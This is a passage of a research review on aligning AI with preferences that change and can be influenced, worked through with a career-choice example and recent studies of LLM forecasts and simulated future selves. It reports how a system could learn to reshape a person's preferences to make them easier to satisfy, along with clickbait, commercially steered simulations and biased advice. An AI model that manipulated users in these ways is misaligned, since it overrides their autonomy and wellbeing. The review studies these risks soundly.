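Chan and colleagues assume that the person's tastes are fixed and that she only has to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, her reward function can change from one round to the next, sometimes because of what the machine does. The machine then needs a rule for choosing which of her reward functions to use. Russell raises the same problem when he asks whether a machine in 2022 should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two.

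Averaging requires deciding how much weight each self should get. But even the simpler rules give different answers for the school leaver. In the earlier example, she values the mine at 4 and the library at 6 now, but would value the mine at 8 as a miner and the library at 7 as a librarian. Suppose the machine has these numbers, and that her tastes change after her first year in either job.

| What the machine tries to satisfy | Job it recommends |
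|---|---|
| The preferences she has at eighteen | Library |
| The preferences she has in each year, added up over one or two years | Library |
| The preferences she has in each year, added up over four years or more | Mine |
| The preferences she has at the end of her career | Mine |
| Every preference she could come to have | Neither |

The second and third rows differ only in how far ahead the machine plans. Over *n* years the mine scores 8*n* − 4 and the library 7*n* − 1, so they are equal at three years and the mine scores higher after that. A machine that plans further ahead has more time to gain from a change in her tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any machine that adds up a person's satisfaction at each point in time will score higher by changing her preferences, if it plans far enough ahead and can make them easier to satisfy.

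Having an AI system plan only a short way ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait, for example, pleases a reader at once but erodes her trust. A short-sighted system keeps offering it, while one that planned further ahead would predict the loss of trust and stop.

An AI system that serves a person's current preferences can keep her in an occupation she comes to hate. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would come to hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The same rule can also make bad preferences permanent. It would keep a person who already believes in conspiracy theories believing in them.

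The last row of the table is based on a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. The machine may act only if the result would be at least as good as if it had done nothing, judged by every reward function the person could come to have. If the school leaver would take the library job without help, steering her to the mine would be worse by her present preferences. If she would take the mining job without help, steering her to the library would be worse by a miner's preferences. The machine would therefore have to leave her to whichever job she was heading for, though it could still help her ask for better pay.

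Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks influencing the person in ways they wouldn't want or is so cautious that often only doing nothing satisfies it. They assume the AI system has full information about how the person's preferences would change, so a better forecast of the school leaver's tastes wouldn't solve the problem.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also allows preferences to change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. This suits tastes that will change with age whatever anyone does, but not a taste for a job that comes from doing it, because the sequence then depends on which job she takes.

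Russell also worries that a machine might gradually mould people into being easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. A machine that judges its success by how content the school leaver is at thirty can succeed either by helping her into a job she likes or by getting her to like whatever job she has. It might show her only cheerful stories about miners, or stop mentioning vacancies at the library until she no longer looked for them. Pat, who got used to the mine because there was nothing else, would count as a success if judged by her answer at thirty. The machine could learn to mould people this way without being programmed to, by trying things and keeping whatever raised their scores.

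Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations, even though influencing people's preferences is normal and unavoidable. They would let the machine act within limits. It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast compared with how they would otherwise have developed, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should be able to look back at the end and endorse what happened. When the machine is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

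The limit on false beliefs would rule out the cheerful stories if they misled her about the dust. The test of looking back is weaker, because she would be glad of either job. The limit on influence depends on what the machine compares her with. If she would otherwise have gone to the library, the mine will change her far more than any conversation with a machine, and it isn't obvious whether all of that change should be attributed to the machine that recommended the mine. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of comparison and the size of each limit, and say that both involve judgements about what is good.

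### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, which are therefore more basic than the preferences themselves. They conclude that a machine should not take a person's preferences as its target. A machine that recorded only that the school leaver ranks the library first would miss her wish to help people find things out, and might never suggest that she consider teaching.

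They call Chan and colleagues' approach a partial solution. It works if she has settled tastes and only needs to learn what they are, since the machine can then aim at her informed preference. If her informed preference changes, the approach doesn't determine which preference to aim at, because the miner's tastes are no better informed than the librarian's. Carroll, also a coauthor here, had earlier reached much the same conclusion mathematically.

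Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose AI system should aim to be a good assistant, by standards that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make the most informed choice she can, without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it takes other people's interests into account. They think developers already do something like this when they ask people to judge whether a system's answers are helpful or harmless, since those people are judging how well the system does its job, not their own preferences.

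A defender of assistance games can reply that uncertainty about preferences already produces much of this behaviour. Russell reports that a machine that is unsure what a person wants has no reason to resist when she tries to switch it off, and may have a reason to let her. He also reports that it avoids disturbing things whose value to her it doesn't know, and that even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it will take actions that give her more options.

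Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason as a trial year. With the probability that mining suits the school leaver at 0.22, a machine that waited until she had found out could expect

0.22 × 9 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 5.9

a year, against 5 if it chose the library for her now, as long as both jobs stay open. A machine that was certain she wanted the library would see no point in waiting.

When an AI system is unsure what a person wants, what it should do depends on why it is unsure. *Vision* (2026), which covers assistants that act without being asked, uses the example of window blinds. If the assistant doesn't know a person's general preference, it might ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows this but not what she is doing today, it might ask whether she is working at the screen. If a sensor is unreliable, it might wait for another reading. She may also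 have no fixed preference for a question to uncover.

The reply works well if the school leaver can find out whether mining suits her, because a machine that is uncertain then has good reason to arrange a visit and keep the library's offer open. It works less well if her values change. Her answers can't settle whether the machine should favour her preferences at eighteen or at thirty, because that isn't a fact about herself that she could report. Waiting doesn't settle it either, since she will change in the meantime. In this case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that the designers need some standard besides her preferences.

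In most cases the two approaches would lead a machine to do the same things for her, but they differ when the machine is confident. A machine that aimed only to satisfy her preferences, and was 99% sure that the mine would suit her better, might send the application itself unless she also strongly preferred to make the choice herself. A good assistant would give her its prediction and leave the application to her. This respects her choice, but it doesn't help her decide how much weight to give her later self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might say that weight is for her to decide.

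*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should attend to what users ask for, the deeper goals behind their requests, and the unstated standards they expect a response to meet. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

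Suppose the school leaver asks Claude to help her write an application to the library. Her immediate desire is for a good letter, and her final goal is presumably a job that suits her. By these standards, Claude should write the letter and could mention that the mine is also hiring and allows visits. If it thought she was making a mistake, it could say so but should still help. The document tells Claude to ask when a request is really ambiguous, but warns it against asking unnecessary questions and assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

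This is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant than to a machine that only satisfies preferences, because it treats her request, her goals and her well-being as separate considerations for Claude to balance. Preferences still matter, and the document accepts, for example, reliance on Claude that a user "would endorse on reflection". That is a sensible test for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is harder to apply to someone who asks Claude to choose her career, since at thirty she might endorse having relied on it whichever job it had chosen. Askell and Carlsmith also say that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, so how a model actually answers her needs to be tested.

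## Tests of AI that predicts preferences or simulates future selves

Instead of a letter, the school leaver might ask an AI system to forecast how she would like each job and which she would come to prefer. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that no such system could make her choice rational. He thinks AI helps with easy choices, such as which film to watch, where a person can rank the options herself but AI can make this faster or more accurate. It can also help when neither option is better but the two aren't equally good, because a conversation with it may suggest a reason she can adopt as her own for committing to one of them. But he thinks AI cannot tell her what an option is worth if she can know that only by living it.

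He makes things easy for the machine by assuming that it is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from whatever data it has. Applied to the school leaver, his argument runs:

1. To calculate which job is best, she needs to know how much each would be worth to her.
2. A system could predict this only from data on how much the jobs were worth to people who did them, and usable data of that kind don't seem to exist.
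3. Even if they did, they would be about other people. The data about her would concern other things, since she has done neither job.
4. An accurate forecast of how she would value each job, before and after it changed her, still wouldn't tell her how much weight to give her present and future preferences.

The last step seems right, since she could not use records of miners or librarians to determine what weight to choose. The second and third steps are more doubtful, because they depend on what data exist and how good a forecast has to be.

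### Whether the data exist

Thousands of miners and librarians have answered surveys about their work, and employers know who stayed and who left. This information may help predict which job a school leaver would prefer, even though it comes from other people. Doctors can similarly learn something about what a drug will probably do for a patient from trials on other patients, even though no patient can both take the drug and go without it at the same time.

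Villiger's complaint about the data is that a miner's utilities and the school leaver's have no common scale, and he sees no way to link them. He accepts that ordinary ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", would allow a clear prediction of how much someone with her profile would like mining. But he objects that the steps between ratings may be unequal, that people may understand the words differently, and that liking is only part of what makes a job valuable. These faults make a forecast rough, but she may not need a precise one. If she could leave the mine freely after a year, a trial would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.8%.

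Villiger also thinks it is pointless to infer preferences from how people behave when making a transformative choice, because they don't know which option is best for them. This is true of new recruits, but much less true of a miner who, after five years underground, quits or turns down a library post. A system could learn from decisions like the miner's and ignore job applications, although the job may have shaped the tastes behind those decisions.

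Current language models can make rough forecasts from a person's profile. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and asked how satisfied each person was with life. All six correctly predicted that average satisfaction rises with income, but they exaggerated the rise by 10% to 31%. Their predictions also varied too little among people at the same income level, with a spread 24% smaller than the real one for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna.

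A forecaster who knows only part of what makes people satisfied should keep her guesses close to the average, so a narrow spread can be appropriate when the aim is to forecast for one person. If GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were the best that its information allowed, a spread two-fifths as wide as that of actual satisfaction would imply a correlation of 0.4 between forecast and satisfaction. The forecasts would then leave about 84% of the variance in satisfaction unexplained. The narrow spread would mislead the school leaver if she used the forecasts to judge how much miners' satisfaction varies, because very unhappy miners would seem rarer than they are.

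In a follow-up, Powdthavee had Claude Sonnet 5 predict the satisfaction of 2,000 of these people at each of ten income levels, leaving the rest of their profiles unchanged. Predicted satisfaction rose strongly with income. The school leaver wants the same exercise with the occupation changed instead of the income. But the survey can't show whether the predictions for altered incomes were right, because it recorded each person's satisfaction at only one income.

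Villiger's third step is aimed at a proposal from bioethics, the "personalized patient preference predictor". It would use a patient's emails and posts, along with data about similar patients, to estimate which treatment she would want if she couldn't say. Villiger answers that her own data only place her in a narrower group. If a system noticed that the school leaver watches caving videos, it could predict that she would like mining only by a rule such as "people who watch caving videos tend to like mining", and the evidence for the rule would come from other people. (His own example is baby videos and parenthood.)

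Villiger correctly describes how such a system would work, but his description gives no reason to expect its forecasts to be wrong. Pettigrew's defence of surveys applies here too, since a person using the system would be learning about her own reactions from other people's. Villiger considers the reply that only accuracy matters, and answers it mainly with the problem of how to weigh the two selves. The accuracy of the forecasts still needs to be tested.

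Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues are more hopeful in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (2026). They propose a system, so far hypothetical, that would combine a simulation of a person's mind with a model of her circumstances. It would run hundreds of simulated lives, group them into a few typical ones, and describe each with a rough likelihood and a story told by the future self who lives it. As evidence that this might be possible, they cite simulations built from interviews, which reproduced people's survey answers with 85% accuracy, comparable to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. But the simulations reproduced attitudes that people already had. This suggests that a system could learn what the school leaver thinks at eighteen, but doesn't show whether it could predict how ten years of working underground would change her opinions.

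### Predicting which life a person would choose

The best evidence that a language model can predict preferences about whole lives comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long and ending with the person's death, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They started from 28 stories and randomly varied the income, the age and year of death, and whether the story mentioned good health or hardship at work. In a sample story that they published but did not use in the study, Mia Cassopolis tours with her brothers in a folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis. Her hardship at work is a lack of privacy on the road and arguments with her siblings about the music.

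Researchers analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the country's adult population, and put the same pairs of options to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model answered before anyone had published the human results, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

| What is used to predict a person's choice | Correlation | How often the two choices agree |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
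| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice on another occasion, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers were more consistent. People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time when they saw the same pair again. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the life most people preferred in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

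But they also estimate that, on average, one person in five truly prefers the less popular life. A system that always correctly predicted the majority's preference would reach a correlation of only about 0.39 with individual choices, and GPT-5.4 was already close to that. To do much better, it would need information about how a particular person differs from the majority. The researchers gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about topics such as work, hardship and risk, but neither step made its predictions meaningfully better. The person's own earlier answer remained the best predictor of their later one.

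When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the amount of income its answers implied trading for a longer life or less hardship at work was within 50% of the human figure. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its trade-offs differed more from people's. The order of the stories affected its immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. A school leaver might therefore get a different answer by asking such a system about "the library or the mine" instead of "the mine or the library".

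All these figures concern choices between descriptions of lives that nobody in the study had lived, and the typical participant spent 2.2 minutes on each pair. Russell thought plot summaries like these might not be enough to show a person which life she would pick. If most people wrongly believed that they would hate mining, a system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat the mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model has recovered people's preferences or copied their biases. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could guess what the school leaver will tell the counsellor, but it provides no evidence about how satisfied she would be at thirty.

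### Conversations with a future self

Some researchers have tried to help people imagine their options more fully instead of predicting which they will choose. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who each faced an important decision between two options. Most of the decisions were about education, careers or moving. The participants described their lives and goals, uploaded a photograph and recorded their voices. The system aged the face by thirty years and cloned the voice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote memories for a future self who had taken one of the options. The participant then talked with an animated version of this future self, which introduced itself as "you from 30 years in the future".

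The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group talked with a future self who had taken option A, another with one who had taken option B, and another with both. A fourth group also talked with a future self who had taken an option the system made up. For instance, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision as they normally would. Conversations usually lasted seven to ten minutes.

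Among people who met only the simulated self who had taken option A, 18.4% (about seven people) moved towards that option, compared with 8.1% (about three) of the control group. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the result for option B was similar. When people met both selves, 34.2% switched, compared with 10.8% of the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who met three selves, 20% chose the new option, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their original two.

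The new option's success is hard to interpret. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers asked the control group whether they would take a path they hadn't considered before, but didn't suggest one. A counsellor who asked the school leaver whether she had thought of surveying might have had the same effect without an aged face or a cloned voice. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist quoted in the article, wishes the control group had talked with a person. He also points out that companies can use novelty to attract buyers to inferior products.

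The experiment measured people's intentions only immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether those who switched chose better. People who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. The experiment also measured how conflicted people felt about the decision, how much control they felt they had, and how connected they felt to their future selves. Some groups improved on some of these measures, but the conversations didn't improve them more than ordinary reflection did.

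Also in 2025, *Possible You*, by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, tested a system designed for exploring careers. It interviews the user, then produces portraits and first-person accounts of six possible futures, three based on careers the user has named and three on patterns in the user's answers. In the paper's example, an eighteen-year-old wants to be an astronaut, a game designer or a travel writer, and the system also shows her futures as a chef, an urban planner and a science teacher. The accounts draw on official labour statistics and mention difficulties as well as successes.

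The experiment divided 209 people aged 18 to 24 into five groups. Each group saw either several future selves, one future self, impersonal descriptions of several careers, an impersonal description of one career, or the US Bureau of Labor Statistics website. People who saw several options felt more connected to their future selves afterwards than people who used the website. Seeing one option had no clear effect on this connection, and seeing either one or several had no clear effect on commitment to a career.

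How realistic people found the material predicted their responses more consistently than which version they saw. Those who found it more realistic also reported more hope, more interest in exploring careers, and especially more commitment to a career. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that the realism may not have caused these differences, since people who already feel close to their futures may find any depiction of those futures more convincing. Some participants were unconvinced, and one said some career profiles seemed "fake". The system used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so a version built on a newer model may well seem more realistic.

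### What a simulated librarian can convey

Suppose the school leaver talks with a simulated self who has worked in the library for thirty years. If the system has good sources, she could learn how much of the day librarians spend enforcing rules, what happens to opening hours when the council cuts its budget, and what librarians commonly regret. The system could also connect this to her own life, perhaps by comparing a slow afternoon at the desk with the quiet hours of her Saturday job. She may never have thought to ask about some of these things, because the library seems familiar to her.

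The simulated self then says that she has been happy as a librarian. A real librarian's contentment may be a poor guide to the school leaver's, but it results from working in a library, whereas the simulated self's contentment comes from a language model following its instructions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed their simulated future selves to show how each option could turn out well because, according to Science News, imagining bad futures can distress people. Such a future self will sound content whether or not the job would suit the user. If the school leaver thinks there is a 0.3 probability that mining would suit her, hearing from a contented simulated miner should not change her estimate.

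A system could do better by showing her bad futures in proportion to how common they are. If three in ten people like her come to love the mine, it could simulate ten future miners, three of them content and seven wishing they had left. This is close to what Register and colleagues propose. The miners' feelings would still be invented, but the proportions would be accurate if the three-in-ten estimate was right. Talking to the simulated miners wouldn't help her check that estimate.

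*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) questions whether an AI system can be someone's digital twin. The term comes from industrial engineering, where engineers can correct a digital twin of a jet engine with measurements from the engine itself. Nobody can correct a simulation of a school leaver at forty-eight in this way until the school leaver reaches that age.

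Villiger doubts that a simulated future self would make a school leaver feel less estranged from the person she might become than she would feel after talking to a real person who was once much like her and has done the job. The evidence so far seems to support his doubt. Unlike the simulation, a cousin who went into the mine three years ago has real experience of the job to describe, though she can still be wrong about the school leaver.

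### Vividness, confidence and steering

Vivid detail can improve a person's choice if it is true and she hadn't thought of it, but it can also make her more confident without making her better informed. Neither experiment can distinguish these effects, because neither followed people into the lives they chose. Perceived realism is particularly hard to interpret. A participant can judge whether a portrait looks like her or whether a story is coherent, but she can't compare the future it depicts with a life she hasn't lived. Someone who would hate space travel might still find a well-written account of a spacewalk realistic.

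A simulated self can steer people even without giving advice. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* notes that the researchers designed the simulated selves not to make suggestions, yet people who met only one tended to move towards its option. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe how a careers service with commercial partners could exploit this. If the mine's owners paid for the service, the school leaver might meet a simulation of herself as a proud, healthy miner but never one of herself as a librarian. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing every option by default and telling users that the futures are invented. Showing both would remove the most obvious bias, but the simulated miner could still sway her by telling a better story.

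Some steering may be unintentional. Science News also reports preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks. Two school leavers with the same tastes could then get different advice because one came from a poorer family. This may sometimes be reasonable, since someone without savings has more to lose from a failed trial year. But a system that assumed poorer people prefer safety would help keep them poor.

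### What a decisive test would need

To find out whether AI can tell people which occupation will suit them, researchers would have to record its predictions before anyone started work. For each school leaver, the system would predict how satisfied she would be as a miner and as a librarian after one, five and ten years, and how likely she would be to choose each job again. The researchers would keep these predictions sealed, because people who see a forecast may conform to it or rebel against it. They would also record the school leaver's own predictions, a counsellor's, and the average ratings of people already in each job. The system would be worth using only if it predicted more accurately than these cheaper methods.

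Register and colleagues compare such predictions to weather forecasts, which can be accurate even though no single day proves them right or wrong. About 30% of the people whom the system gave a 30% chance of loving the mine should come to love it. But if 30% of all the people came to love it, a system could pass that test by giving everyone a 30% chance. It would also have to identify who was more likely than others to love the mine.

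Even this wouldn't be enough to show that the system could help anyone choose. Cheerful people may be satisfied in almost any job. Suppose the cheerful half of the school leavers would rate either job 8 and the gloomy half would rate either job 5. A system could predict all these ratings perfectly and still give nobody a reason to prefer one job to the other. To help someone choose, it must predict how differently a particular kind of person would rate the two jobs.

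The test therefore needs random assignment, or something close to it. If people choose for themselves, most of the miners will be people who expected to like mining, and researchers won't learn how the others would have fared. To avoid forcing anyone into a job, researchers could recruit people willing to take either one and assign them by lottery. They could also study training schemes that already hold a lottery when they have too many applicants, or compare applicants who scored just above and just below the mark for admission.

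Suppose the system recommends the mine to half the participants and the library to the other half, and lots decide where everyone goes. These average ratings would show that it works:

| The system's sealed recommendation | Average rating if assigned to the mine | Average rating if assigned to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Library | 6.0 | 6.5 |

People would be half a point better off, on average, in the job the system recommended. If life satisfaction varied as much as it does among people at the same income level in Powdthavee's data, researchers would need about 590 participants, divided equally among the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting this pattern. The researchers would have to stay in touch with every participant for years, including those who quit, because losing track of the unhappiest miners would make them overestimate how satisfied people were with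 mining.

The same test could show how much doing a job makes people prefer it. After ten years, the researchers would ask everyone which of the two jobs they would choose at the same pay. Because people were assigned to the jobs by lot, the two groups would have started with similar tastes. If 80% of those assigned to the mine preferred mining, and 30% of those assigned to the library did, the jobs would have caused the difference.

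The main practical drawback is time, because a ten-year test would evaluate a model that was ten years out of date by the end. Researchers could get a partial answer sooner from past lotteries by giving a current model only what people had written or said at eighteen and asking it to predict how they felt at thirty. They would have to make sure that the later answers weren't in the model's training data. They could also run a shorter trial in which some applicants saw the forecasts or met simulated future selves, some talked with a person who had done the job, and others received no help. The trial would need to measure both how sure people were of their choices and how happy they were in their jobs two years later, because simulated selves might increase confidence without making people happier.
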